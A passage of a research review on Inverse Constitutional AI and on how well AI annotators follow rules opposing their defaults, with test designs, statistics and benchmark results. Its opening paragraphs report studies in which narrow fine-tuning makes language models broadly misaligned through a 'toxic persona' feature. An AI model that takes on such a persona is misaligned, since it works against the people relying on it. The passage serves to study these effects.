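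A narrow lesson may spread because training changes the model's persona. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a theory that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that further examples shift it towards the character that best explains them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a "toxic persona" feature inside OpenAI's models that strongly controls the effect. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to undo the misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment rates of up to 62% in ordinary models just from adjusting individual persona features. But fine-tuning on human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas questions and answers based on the same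 stories did. The form of the material therefore matters, and a list of rules may not have the same effect as a set of training examples.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a rival argument that training reaches the broad change more easily than the narrow one. This wouldn't help explain an opposite persona in a constitutional annotator, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

Studies of examples placed in a prompt are closer to the annotator's situation, though most of them concern classification. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models examples with reversed labels and scored them against the correct labels, so a model that fully followed the examples would score 0%. Large models scored below chance, but the GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that small models still can't follow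 reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models to follow instructions can also make this harder, and that training them on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially fewer examples to take on a persona than to reverse sentiment labels. *Right vs. Right* (2024), which tested models on ethical dilemmas, suggests that about five or more examples are necessary to convey a preference between two values consistently. A capable model could therefore plausibly adopt an opposite persona from five rules. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices stayed close to its defaults on reversed AlpacaEval labels, which is evidence against this being a general effect.

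How the tester explains the rules may also matter. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The annotator in the Findeis experiments gets rules that favour bad responses but no reason for them. Telling it that the rules help find bad responses might keep it from reversing its other preferences, and would be easy to try.

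### Reversing only one rule

A better test would make it impossible to succeed by reversing everything. For example, the designer could take the existing aligned set, which has ten pairs each for truthfulness, helpfulness and politeness, and reverse only the truthfulness labels. The correct choice would then be the false answer in the truthfulness pairs, but still the helpful answer in the helpfulness pairs and the polite answer in the politeness pairs.

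An annotator whose defaults match all the original labels, as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did, gets 20 of the 30 pairs right by following those defaults and 10 by reversing them. It gets all 30 only if it learns the direction of each rule separately.

There are eight ways to set the direction of three rules. The scores depend only on how many rules the designer reverses:

| Rules reversed | Ways to do it | Follows its defaults | Reverses its defaults | Better of the two | Learns each rule |
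|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| One | 3 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Two | 3 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The aligned and unaligned sets are the first and last rows. They are the only two versions in which an annotator can score perfectly by keeping all its defaults or reversing all of them. In the six mixed versions, either strategy gets at most 20. At the prices Findeis and colleagues report, six runs of all eight versions would cost less than $10.

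Mixed versions also have an advantage over the orthogonal set because they use preferences that the tester has already measured. The orthogonal set works only if the annotator has no preference on the chosen subjects, and PairRM's 73% shows how easily that condition can fail.

The hint about bad samples also loses its advantage when the designer reverses only truthfulness, because it is then right for ten pairs and wrong for twenty.

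Mixed labels would make it harder for the algorithm to rank rules. With truthfulness reversed, "select the response with false information" is right on ten pairs and irrelevant to the rest, for a net score of +10. "Select the better response" is right on twenty pairs and wrong on ten, which is also +10. The correct narrow rule therefore ranks no higher than a vague one that misleads the annotator on every truthfulness pair. If the annotator did poorly, the cause might be the selection of rules and not its ability to follow them.

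The tester should report a separate score for each rule. An annotator might learn to choose false answers but, as the opposite-persona hypothesis suggests, also start choosing useless and rude replies. If it got all ten truthfulness pairs right and only three of ten for each of the other two rules, its total of 16 out of 30 would look like guessing, but the separate scores would make the problem obvious.

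### How much thirty pairs can show

An annotator that guesses on 30 independent pairs gets 20 or more right about 4.9% of the time. A score of 20 is therefore only just distinguishable from guessing, and the 95% range around it runs from roughly 49% to 81%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual formula for error bars, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, makes them far too small on datasets of this size. In the extreme case of the default annotator's perfect score on the aligned set, where $p = 1$, the formula gives an error of exactly zero, even though the annotator could still make mistakes on new pairs.

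Even these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but the ten pairs for each rule share a question. If an annotator's answers to one question are either all right or all wrong, the dataset contains only three independent results. An annotator that guesses would then have a 1 in 2 chance of getting at least 20 of the 30 pairs right, and a 1 in 8 chance of getting all 30 right.

Real pairs probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group of ten, the standard error grows by a factor of

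$$\sqrt{1 + 9\rho}$$

This correction factor is 1 when the results are independent and about 3.2 when they always agree. Corrections this large occur in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks.

Repeating the experiment doesn't solve this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation in a model's answers to fixed questions from the variation due to having a limited sample of questions:

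$$\text{total variance} = \text{prediction variance} + \text{data variance}$$

The spread over six runs does not include the second kind, which would stay the same until the tester added pairs. The paper also recommends comparing two models question by question, which can reveal much smaller differences than comparing their overall scores. A tester could do this with the constitutional annotator and the reversed default annotator, since both judge the same pairs.

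Testing each constitution on the pairs used to write it is another problem, because some rules will fit those pairs by luck. A rule can pass the algorithm's relevance filter by being relevant to only three pairs in a set of thirty. A useless rule that applies to three pairs has a one in eight chance of being right on all of them, so about five out of forty such rules would look perfect. Ranking the rules by net score makes the lucky ones less likely to reach the final constitution, but doesn't exclude them.

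Clifford and colleagues found that agreement fell from 66.4% on training pairs to 64.5% on unseen pairs when a language model applied the constitution, and from 69.5% to 60.7% when the rules decided by simple majority vote. The accuracy of the rules themselves could fall much further. In one case, with DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, the selected rules were right on an average of 88% of the training pairs they applied to, but only 59% of the unseen ones. These experiments used at least 520 training pairs, so the drop could be larger with thirty.

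Holding back some of the thirty pairs at random wouldn't fix this, because questions about the US capital would end up in both sets. The published rule about incorrect details of the US capital would then work perfectly on the held-back pairs but fail on a question about the boiling point of water. For each rule, the tester needs one set of questions for writing the constitution and a different set for testing it. With ten questions in each set, an annotator that guessed would get all ten test pairs right only about once in a thousand tries.

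## Does reproducing the labels show that the intended value was recovered?

Reproducing the labels doesn't show that the intended value was recovered. High agreement shows that an annotator with a particular constitution made mostly the same choices as the designer's rule on the test pairs. Other rules can lead to the same choices on those pairs, and the annotator can fall back on its own preferences wherever the constitution doesn't decide. To claim recovery, a tester has to compare the constitution with the intended value and try it on pairs where rival rules give different labels.

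### Three rules for one pair

In the politeness pair, a user asks "Can you help me?" and the cheerful reply is labeled better than the grudging one. The designers' rule is politeness, but "choose the more enthusiastic reply" and "choose the reply that offers help without reluctance" give the same label.

The overlap comes from how Findeis and colleagues made the data. To generate the losing replies, they asked in the prompt how somebody would answer "rudely and lazily", offering to help "but not enthusiastically". Each losing reply should therefore be rude, lazy and unenthusiastic, so the ten pairs probably fit all three rules equally well.

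A designer can separate the rules with pairs in which they conflict. Here are three invented ones, all answering the same question:

| Reply 1 | Reply 2 | More polite | More enthusiastic | Less reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly. What do you need?" | "Ooh, a fun one! Spit it out, genius!" | 1 | 2 | neither |
| "I'd rather not, I'm afraid, but I will if you wish." | "Sure. Hurry up and ask." | 1 | neither | 2 |
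| "I'm not sure I should, but wow, I'd love to!" | "Yes. Please tell me what you need." | neither | 1 | 2 |

If the intended value is politeness, Reply 1 should win the top two pairs. An annotator that has learned to look for enthusiasm gets the top pair wrong, and one that has learned to look for willingness gets the middle pair wrong. The bottom pair would help a designer whose intended value was enthusiasm or willingness.

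More data helps only if it includes such conflicts. Suppose that a rival rule disagrees with the true one on a share $\delta$ of pairs. An annotator that follows the rival perfectly will match $1-\delta$ of the labels, and a random sample of $n$ pairs will contain no disagreement at all with probability

$$(1-\delta)^n$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, a test with thirty pairs would miss the difference about 21% of the time, and one with a hundred pairs would miss it about 0.6% of the time. But if one prompt makes every losing reply both rude and unenthusiastic, $\delta$ is close to zero, and thousands more pairs from that prompt would hardly help.

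### When the ambiguity matters

Researchers who study reward learning call this problem partial identifiability: the data narrows down the possible reward functions without singling one out. The Bradley–Terry formula for preferences gives a simple example. Take any reward $r(x,y)$ and add an amount $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x)$$

The difference between two responses to the same prompt stays the same, because $b(x)$ cancels:

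$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The two rewards therefore predict identical preferences, and no number of preference pairs could be used to distinguish them. This does no harm if a developer only compares responses to the same prompt. It would matter if the developer used the scores to find the worst conversations in a log, since $b(x)$ could make a good answer to one prompt score lower than a bad answer to another.

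As with the added $b(x)$, the harm from rival written rules depends on how they are used. "Polite" and "enthusiastic" are interchangeable as long as every future pair looks like the ten in the dataset. But they favor different replies when a customer writes to cancel a dead relative's account, where the most enthusiastic reply would be a terrible choice. Unlike the ambiguity from $b(x)$, this one disappears once the designer adds pairs on which the two rules disagree.

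Findeis and colleagues connect the problem to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for cases where many models fit the same data about equally well. They therefore warn that a constitution with no harmful rules doesn't show that the data is free of harmful biases. They also argue that a harmful rule that fits the labels is worth finding even if no rater consciously used it, because a reward model trained on the same labels might learn it too.

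### The printed constitutions and the designers' rules

For each constructed set, Findeis and colleagues print the constitutions with the best, median and worst agreement. They say the constitutions often correspond closely to the designers' rules. The following table pairs each designer's rule with the nearest rule in that set's best constitution.

| Designers' rule | Nearest rule in the best constitution | How well it matches |
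|---|---|---|
| Truthful over false | Aligns with facts and avoids speculation | Close |
| Helpful over useless | Directly answers the question | Narrower |
| Polite over impolite | Has a positive and helpful tone | Overlaps |
| Cats over dogs | Features a cat instead of a dog | Exact |
| Green over blue | Focuses on appearance and the colour blue | Opposite |
| Lemon over raspberry | Emphasises lemon ice cream | Close |

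The constitutions captured politeness less well than their agreement scores might suggest. None of the six printed for the aligned and unaligned sets contains the word "polite", "impolite" or "rude". They favour willingness, eagerness and a positive tone, or the lack of them. The best unaligned constitution, which matched all thirty labels, lists "Lacks enthusiasm" first. That describes the losing replies accurately, because the researchers' prompt asked for unenthusiastic replies, but it isn't the rule the researchers say they tested.

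Truthfulness was recovered better. The best unaligned constitution has a rule favouring inaccurate information, which reverses the designers' rule in nearly the same words. The next rule favours "incorrect details about the US capital", which describes a question in the dataset rather than a value.

The algorithm couldn't make this distinction from the thirty pairs. Both rules select the false answer in the ten capital-city pairs and should be irrelevant to the other twenty, so both get a net score of about +10. The problem also affects the travel question in the worst unaligned constitution, where one rule favours a response without specific details about the destination. The researchers' prompt for those responses had banned destination names.

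Some of the rules don't state a preference. The worst orthogonal constitution favours a response that "mentions a specific flavor (lemon, raspberry)", which both ice cream replies do, so a person reading the rule couldn't tell which flavour the labels favoured. The rule still passed the filter, which requires more correct votes than incorrect ones, so GPT-3.5-Turbo presumably took it to mean lemon more often than raspberry.

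### Which colour did the labels favour?

The designers' stated colour rule prefers green over blue, but the best printed constitution has two rules that favour blue and the median one has one. None of the three printed constitutions has a rule that favours green.

If the labels did favour green, rules that favoured blue would have been wrong on the ten colour pairs, and the filter should have removed them. An annotator that followed those rules anyway would have matched at most about 20 of the 30 labels, but the best run matched 29.

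Another clue is in the paper's appendix, which lists the two words that the researchers inserted into the prompt for each rule. The lists for pets and ice cream begin with the preferred option, cat and lemon, while the list for colours begins with blue.

Judging from the constitutions and prompts, the labels almost certainly favour blue, and the paper probably states the rule the wrong way round. In the README for their code, Findeis and colleagues name a configuration for the orthogonal experiment and show a sample pair in which a cat story beats a dog story, but they don't give the colour labels there. Anyone with the dataset could settle this by reading ten labels.

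The reported agreement scores would still be correct, because the researchers calculated them from the labels and not from the wording in the paper. But a perfect annotator given the three stated rules would match only 20 of the 30 labels, and a tester might conclude that it was bad at following instructions. A tester who graded the constitutions against the stated rules would mark the best one wrong on colour, even though it described the data correctly. Before using a constructed dataset, a tester should therefore check that the labels follow each rule in the direction its description states.

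### A list of rules leaves decisions open

Even a constitution with the right rules doesn't fully determine an annotator's choices. Clifford and colleagues make this argument by dividing the process into three roles:

- The **discoverer** reads labelled pairs and proposes rules.
- The **annotator**, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this subject, applies one rule to one pair and votes for a response or marks the rule as not applicable.
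- The **executor** turns the whole constitution into a final choice.

In the experiments of Findeis and colleagues, the executor was a language model that read five rules and picked a response. It could just as well be a simple formula that counts the votes. Here is an invented example for the politeness pair:

| Rule | Accuracy on training pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| More enthusiastic | 90% | polite reply |
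| Longer | 60% | rude reply |
| More informal | 55% | rude reply |

A majority vote selects the rude reply, while a priority vote, which follows the applicable rule with the highest training accuracy, selects the polite one. A language model might select either, and the text of the constitution doesn't determine which is right.

Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They selected 30 rules for each of the 18 combinations of six models and three datasets. They also trained two kinds of executor on the votes: a decision tree, which checks a few rules in sequence, and LightGBM, which combines many small trees. The table shows average agreement with human labels on unseen pairs for the original algorithm and for ICAI+, the team's revised version.

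| Executor | Original algorithm | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The executors with similar scores didn't always make the same choices. With the original rules, the language model and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs. Their scores allowed them to agree on as many as 96%, so most of the disagreement didn't follow from the difference in their accuracy.

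The weak results for decision trees have a mathematical explanation. A tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote over $d$ rules, where $d$ is odd, needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points, which is 16,384 for 29 rules. A tree small enough for a person to read can use only a few of the rules, so it suits a priority vote better than a majority vote.

### How a judge can fill the gaps

Clifford and colleagues suggest that the language model did better than the majority vote partly because it used its own preferences. These can affect which rules it treats as important, how it interprets vague wording and which criteria it adds to those in the constitution. If they are right, some of the model's agreement with the labels comes from its own preferences rather than from the constitution.

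A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let $c$ be the share of pairs that the rules decide, $q$ the share of those that they decide correctly, and $d$ the judge's default agreement with the labels on the remaining pairs:

$$\text{agreement} = cq + (1-c)d$$

Suppose the rules decide 40% of pairs and get 75% of those right. If the judge guesses on the rest, it scores 60%. If it has defaults like GPT-4o's on the original AlpacaEval labels, with $d = 0.73$, it scores about 74%. On reversed labels, $d$ falls to 0.27, and the judge would score only 46% with rules of the same quality. The constitution contributes equally in all three cases, but the scores differ by up to 28 points.

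Instructions to the annotator don't reliably prevent this. Findeis and colleagues told the annotator to choose at random when no rule applied, but their appendix says the same prompt relies on the model's knowledge of human preferences "to fill in the gaps in the constitution".

For example, the researchers' best AlpacaEval constitution for the original labels matched 72% of the test labels, but its first rule favours responses that include redundant information. They later had GPT-4o-mini apply a nearly identical rule to the full dataset. The rule was relevant to about 47 of the 648 pairs and matched people's preferences on 45% of those. That is too few pairs to show that people dislike redundancy, but the result doesn't support the idea that they want it. GPT-4o matched 72.6% of the labels with no constitution, so the judge may have scored well despite this rule.

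In a more extreme case from Clifford and colleagues, DeepSeek v3.1 wrote a constitution for AlpacaEval in which at least half of the 30 rules applied to none of the 128 test pairs. On average, about two rules applied to each pair. When DeepSeek judged the pairs using this constitution, it matched 68.0% of the labels, the highest score of the six models on that dataset. A majority vote of the rules matched 61.7%. DeepSeek may have beaten the vote by weighing the applicable rules better, but it is at least as plausible that it relied on its own preferences.

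Running the judge without a constitution would show whether the rules helped, but the team's results table doesn't include that test. The Findeis experiments suggest that this baseline would have been hard to beat. On the larger AlpacaEval set, GPT-4o's default judgments matched about 66% of the original labels. In the newer study, GPT-4o with 30 rules matched 64.1% of the labels in a different AlpacaEval sample. Because the samples and prompts differ, these results don't show that the rules made GPT-4o worse, but a score in the mid-60s isn't evidence that they helped.

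An irrelevant constitution, like the one about cats and dogs that Henneking and Beger tried on their constructed data, is another useful control. They also used it on two existing datasets:

| Dataset | Irrelevant rules | Rules from the three algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed from five known principles | 62.5% | 92–94% |
| UltraFeedback, pairs with a large difference in ratings | 47.0% | 71–76% |
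| Anthropic's harmlessness data, original labels | 56.6% | 60.6–60.8% |

They describe the last two controls as about 50%, the rate expected from random choices. That is fair for UltraFeedback, but on the harmlessness data random guessing would very rarely reach 56.6% over 500 pairs, so the judge's defaults probably contributed there too. The extracted rules beat irrelevant ones by only about four points on that dataset, compared with 30 on the constructed one.

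### What ICAI+ improves

Clifford and colleagues found that the original algorithm often produces rules that are either too narrow to matter or so broad that the executor has to interpret them. ICAI+ changes the discovery step by testing each candidate rule on up to 100 training pairs and dropping it early if it rarely applies or isn't accurate enough. In most of the experiments, the cut-offs were 2% of pairs for relevance and 55% for accuracy. If a rule's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the discoverer rewrites it using examples of where it worked and where it failed.

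The rewritten rules tend to include exceptions. One favours specific details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity". Such an exception resolves a conflict that the original list would have left to the executor.

Majority voting gained about four points on unseen pairs, while the language model gained one, which is well within the margin of error. The two also agreed on more pairs, 78.4% instead of 73.4%. The model's advantage nearly vanished once the rules improved, which supports the view that the model had been compensating for poor rules. Developers can therefore use vote counts, which anyone can inspect, and lose little accuracy.

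ICAI+ did much less to make different models interpret the rules the same way. The team took ten rules from each of the six discoverers and had all six models vote on them.

| Agreement between votes | Is the rule relevant? | Which response does it favour? |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, original rules | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Different models, ICAI+ rules | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| Same model asked twice, original rules | 87.0% | 80.5% |

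The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% for the original rules, but its detailed results give 72.2%, and 73.0% is the ICAI+ figure.

Much of the disagreement comes from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models, which agreed with each of the others only 65–67% of the time on the original rules. Without it, average agreement between different models rises to 75%, and DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed with each other 80% of the time. Stronger models may therefore share an interpretation more often than the overall average suggests, although a fair test would compare their agreement with each other to how often each agrees with itself.

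Different models can also find different rules in the same data. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini matched 65.7% and 66.0% of the unseen labels. DeepSeek's rules favour responses that show understanding of the user's concern, consider relationships and stay in character. GPT-4o-mini's rules favour inviting the user to say more, giving advice about cash flow and not mentioning earlier recipe failures. The team picked this example because the scores were close, so it shows that very different constitutions can score almost the same, but not how often this happens. Each model judged with its own constitution, and a rule about recipe failures can't decide many conversations, so the close scores could partly reflect similar default preferences in the two models.

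ICAI+ makes a constitution easier to apply without a language model, but the experiments can't show whether it gets closer to the raters' reasons, because none of the three datasets has a known rule behind its labels. Running ICAI+ on a constructed set would be an easy way to start finding out.

### Measuring recovery

Most available measures can't tell a true rule from a good rival. Take the ten pairs about the US capital. The intended value is "prefer the truthful answer", and the rival is "prefer the answer that names Washington". In the ideal case, where an annotator applies both rules perfectly, the measures would give these results:

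| Measure | Truthful answer | Names Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on unseen pairs with the same question | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy where the rule applies | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage of the thirty-pair set | 33% | 33% |
| Picks out the ten truthfulness pairs | yes | yes |
| Matches the intended value | yes | no |
| Agreement on new factual questions | 100% | about 50%, by guessing |

Checking agreement on unseen pairs detects rules that fit the training data by luck. It doesn't detect a rival rule that fits the labels throughout the dataset, unless the unseen pairs differ from the training pairs in a way that makes the rival rule and the intended value give different labels.

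**Accuracy and coverage** describe single rules. Clifford and colleagues define coverage as the share of pairs to which a rule applies, and accuracy as the share of those where its vote matches the label. *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit that Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, presents as an extension of Inverse Constitutional AI, combines them into a measure of strength:

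$$\text{strength} = 2(\text{accuracy} - 0.5) \times \text{coverage}$$

A rule's strength equals its correct votes minus its incorrect votes, divided by the total number of pairs. This is the original algorithm's net score on a scale from −1 to 1. On AlpacaEval, a rule favouring numbered lists applied to 12.2% of pairs and was right on 73.4% of those, for a strength of 0.06. A rule favouring overly long responses applied to 80.4% of pairs and was right on 52.2% of those, for a strength of 0.04. Strength is useful for describing a dataset, but a rule and its perfect rival always have the same strength.

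Good scores for single rules don't guarantee a better constitution. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of choosing rules from the same candidates. One took the rules with the highest net scores, and the other chose a set that worked well together in a majority vote. With the original algorithm, a language model matched 64.1% of unseen labels using the first constitution and 64.5% using the second. Choosing by net score tended to produce several near-copies of the same rule, so two constitutions could perform equally well even though a reader could learn much less from one of them.

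**Recovery of known groups** tests whether a method can work out which pairs follow the same rule in a dataset built from several rules. Findeis and colleagues describe an independent MIT project, also called Inverse Constitutional AI, that took this approach. Its groups followed the topics of the conversations instead of the preferences, and it failed to extract a constitution. The capital-city pairs could not reveal this failure, because each rule has its own topic. For the test to be meaningful, each rule has to appear in several topics, and each topic has to include several rules.

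Henneking and Beger used constructed data, in which five principles were equally common, to check whether their second revised algorithm groups pairs by principle. The algorithm picks out sets of three similar pairs before writing any rules. In each of the top five sets, at least two of the three pairs came from the same principle. This would be true of about half of random sets, but of five random sets in a row only about 3% of the time. The algorithm therefore found some real structure, but the third pair in a set may come from a different principle and mislead the model when it writes the rule.

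Comparing the extracted rules with the known ones comes closest to measuring recovery. Henneking and Beger also tried this, using a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how similar the extracted rules were to the five true principles. They matched each extracted rule to its best counterpart and averaged the ratings.

| Constitution | Similarity to the true principles | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|
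| True principles | 5.8 | not reported |
| Original algorithm | 5.0 | 92% |
| First revision | 5.0 | 94% |
| Second revision | 5.4 | 93% |
| Irrelevant rules | 2.2 | 62.5% |

The true principles scored only 5.8 when compared with themselves, although identical lists should score close to 10. Henneking and Beger acknowledge that this raises doubts about the judge, and suggest comparing the other scores with 5.8 instead of 10. On that basis, all three algorithms produced rules much closer to the true ones than the irrelevant rules were. Henneking and Beger also call the second revision's average gain of 0.4 points over the original significant. But that is a total of two points across five principles, from a judge that scored identical lists far below 10, so the ranking of the three algorithms is uncertain.

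A multiple-choice test would probably work better. The tester could show several readers an extracted rule and ask which of four values it describes: the intended value or one of three plausible rivals, such as enthusiasm, willingness and brevity. Readers who guessed would be right 25% of the time. To check the test before using it, the tester should include the intended value itself as one of the extracted rules, and readers should identify it nearly every time. "Lacks enthusiasm" would probably fail this test as a description of rudeness, even though it helped GPT-3.5-Turbo match all thirty reversed labels.

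## How well do current AI annotators follow criteria that oppose their defaults?

Recent models can follow explicit rules almost perfectly in simple tests if they reason before answering. They do less well when they also have to assess the responses themselves. Most of this evidence comes from rules that oppose habits such as giving good answers high numbers or always naming a winner. There appears to be no published study of how often the newest models choose false, rude or harmful replies when told to.

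### Turning a scoring scale upside down

Many LLM judges score one response at a time on a numbered scale, with a description of what each number means. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A judge that gave a summary 4 on the original scale should give it 2 on the reversed one. They converted each reversed score back by subtracting it from 6 (or from 11 on a ten-point scale) and counted how often the result equalled the original score.

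Some scores would differ anyway, because these models don't always repeat themselves, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Each judge therefore scored everything twice on the original scale, and the team calculated a deficit:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

$A_{\text{floor}}$ is the agreement between the two original runs, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the agreement between the original scores and the converted ones. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its scores in the original runs, but only 80.8% matched after the reversal, a drop of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4 had a similar match rate after the reversal, 81.9%, but it had repeated only 86.2% of its scores in the original runs, so its drop was about 4 points.

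| Benchmark | Smallest deficit (points) | Largest deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 2.7 (Qwen3.5-27B) | 24.9 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| BiGGen-Bench | 0.8 (GPT-5-mini) | 24.2 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| MT-Bench, ten-point scale | 6.7 (GPT-5-mini) | 33.3 (Gemma-4-31B) |
| JudgeBench | 0.0 (GPT-5.4) | 16.1 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| RewardBench | 1.7 (GPT-5.4) | 22.2 (Gemma-4-31B) |

The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and above two points, the team's threshold for a meaningful effect, in 30. The proprietary models' results on JudgeBench and RewardBench are less certain than the rest because their percentages are consistent with samples of only about 60 items.

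The test changes only the number each summary should receive. An excellent summary still counts as excellent, so reluctance to reward bad work can't explain the deficit. A more likely cause is that high numbers nearly always mean "good" in the text that models learn from. This association can also confound tests of opposed values. If a tester asks for scores from 1 to 5 and defines 5 as "very rude", the scale conflicts with both the model's preference for politeness and its tendency to treat high numbers as good. Asking for A or B avoids the second conflict.

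The judges mostly followed the new scale. A judge that ignored the reversal would match its own scores only where it gave a 3. But GPT-4o-mini, which had the largest deficit on SummEval, still matched 65% of its scores. Under exact matching, a one-point slip also counts as much as a complete reversal.

Kim and colleagues suggest scoring in both directions and averaging the results. This raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but much of the gain seems to come from averaging any two scores. Across 20 settings, averaging one run from each direction never clearly beat both alternatives, which were averaging two runs in one direction or two in the other.

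### A rule against naming a winner

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that opposes a different default. Their benchmark, TradeoffBench, compares two responses on five pass-or-fail criteria, such as correctness, completeness and concision. A response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If one response is more complete and the other more concise, the judge must answer that the winner is undetermined. The prompt bans weighting the criteria or counting which response wins more of them.

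To rule out reading errors, the team gave judges a list of which response was better on each criterion, without the responses themselves. Six open-weight models, run without reasoning, correctly judged all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 ties. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still named a winner at rates ranging from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

The team then swapped the labels A and B. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response both times, and it was always the response that won more criteria. The models were following the majority rule that the prompt had banned. Other choices depended on position. Mistral-Small-24B named a winner on 119 pairs in one order and on 129 pairs in the other, with no overlap, and only when the response that won more criteria was labelled A.

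Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. Three models with reasoning on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. With reasoning off and otherwise identical settings, the same models chose the majority's response in both orders in 376 cases.

Judges then had to read actual responses and assess the criteria themselves. With the rule for conflicts in the prompt, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in none of the 400 conflict cases, while Qwen3.8-27B named one in 31 and Qwen3-8B in 84. Without the rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it didn't say what trade-off it had made.

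These were short tasks with checkable criteria, such as comparing two numbers. The team also used 23 harder pairs, on which four people had all agreed that the responses conflicted on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable answers, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. In each of these cases, the model had applied the rule correctly to its own assessment of the three criteria, but that assessment differed from people's.

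### Following any written principle

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a reward model that could follow any principle a developer wrote. They collected 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set aside 50 for a benchmark called RABench. Ten language models responded to each prompt while trying to follow the principle. Four other runs of language models then ranked the responses, and an algorithm found the ranking that most of them supported. Two people checked each ranking, and 1,002 remained after this check, equivalent to 31,806 preference pairs.

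| Annotator | Accuracy on RABench | Helped create the labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | yes |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | no |

Three of these models helped create the labels they were then tested on. RewardAnything didn't, but it was trained on labels that the team produced in a similar way. The scores may therefore partly measure agreement with a particular group of judges.

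The principles also rarely oppose a model's defaults. Typical ones ask for an encouraging tone or for clear language without jargon. A version of RewardAnything trained and tested without any principles still scored 67.4%. An annotator can evidently do fairly well on RABench by choosing generally good responses, so a high score is weak evidence of how it would handle a principle that favours bad ones.

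Another of the team's tests comes closer to opposing the models' defaults. The hard part of RM-Bench, an existing benchmark, pairs a correct, concise answer with a wrong one that is more detailed and better formatted. The team told the models to put accuracy ahead of presentation. GPT-4.1 scored 85.7% on the easy pairs and 69.5% on the hard ones, so the instruction didn't fully overcome the appeal of a polished answer. RewardAnything fell only from 89.4% to 84.4%, but its training may not be the reason, since Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, fell by only two points.

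*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song et al., 2025) contains the closest thing to a reversed set with the criterion supplied. Its data came from 10,794 Chatbot Arena votes on creative and everyday requests. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria that would justify choosing A and another that would justify choosing B. Each pair therefore became two test items with opposite correct answers, one agreeing with the human vote and one contradicting it.

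Jia and colleagues call the contradicting half more challenging, and say that LLM judges given the criteria still showed "significant internal bias". But GPT-4.1 recognised the preferred response with 92.0% accuracy, and a 4-billion-parameter model the team trained for the task reached 97.3%. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both responses, which probably made the right choice fairly obvious. Two people checked 50 of the pairs and found both responses acceptable over 92% of the time, so the criteria seldom demanded a bad answer. Contradicting the human vote also doesn't always mean opposing a model's defaults, since the best of seven ordinary reward models matched only 69% of the votes.

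### Instructions that go against training

*Inverse IFEval* (2025), from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, tests whether models can write what their training discourages. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, cover eight kinds of instruction, including requests for code without comments, text with intentional flaws, and deliberately incorrect answers. The requests for incorrect answers are the closest to an unaligned set for truthfulness. The scores below are for the English questions.

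| Model | All eight kinds | Deliberately incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.2% | 58.4% |
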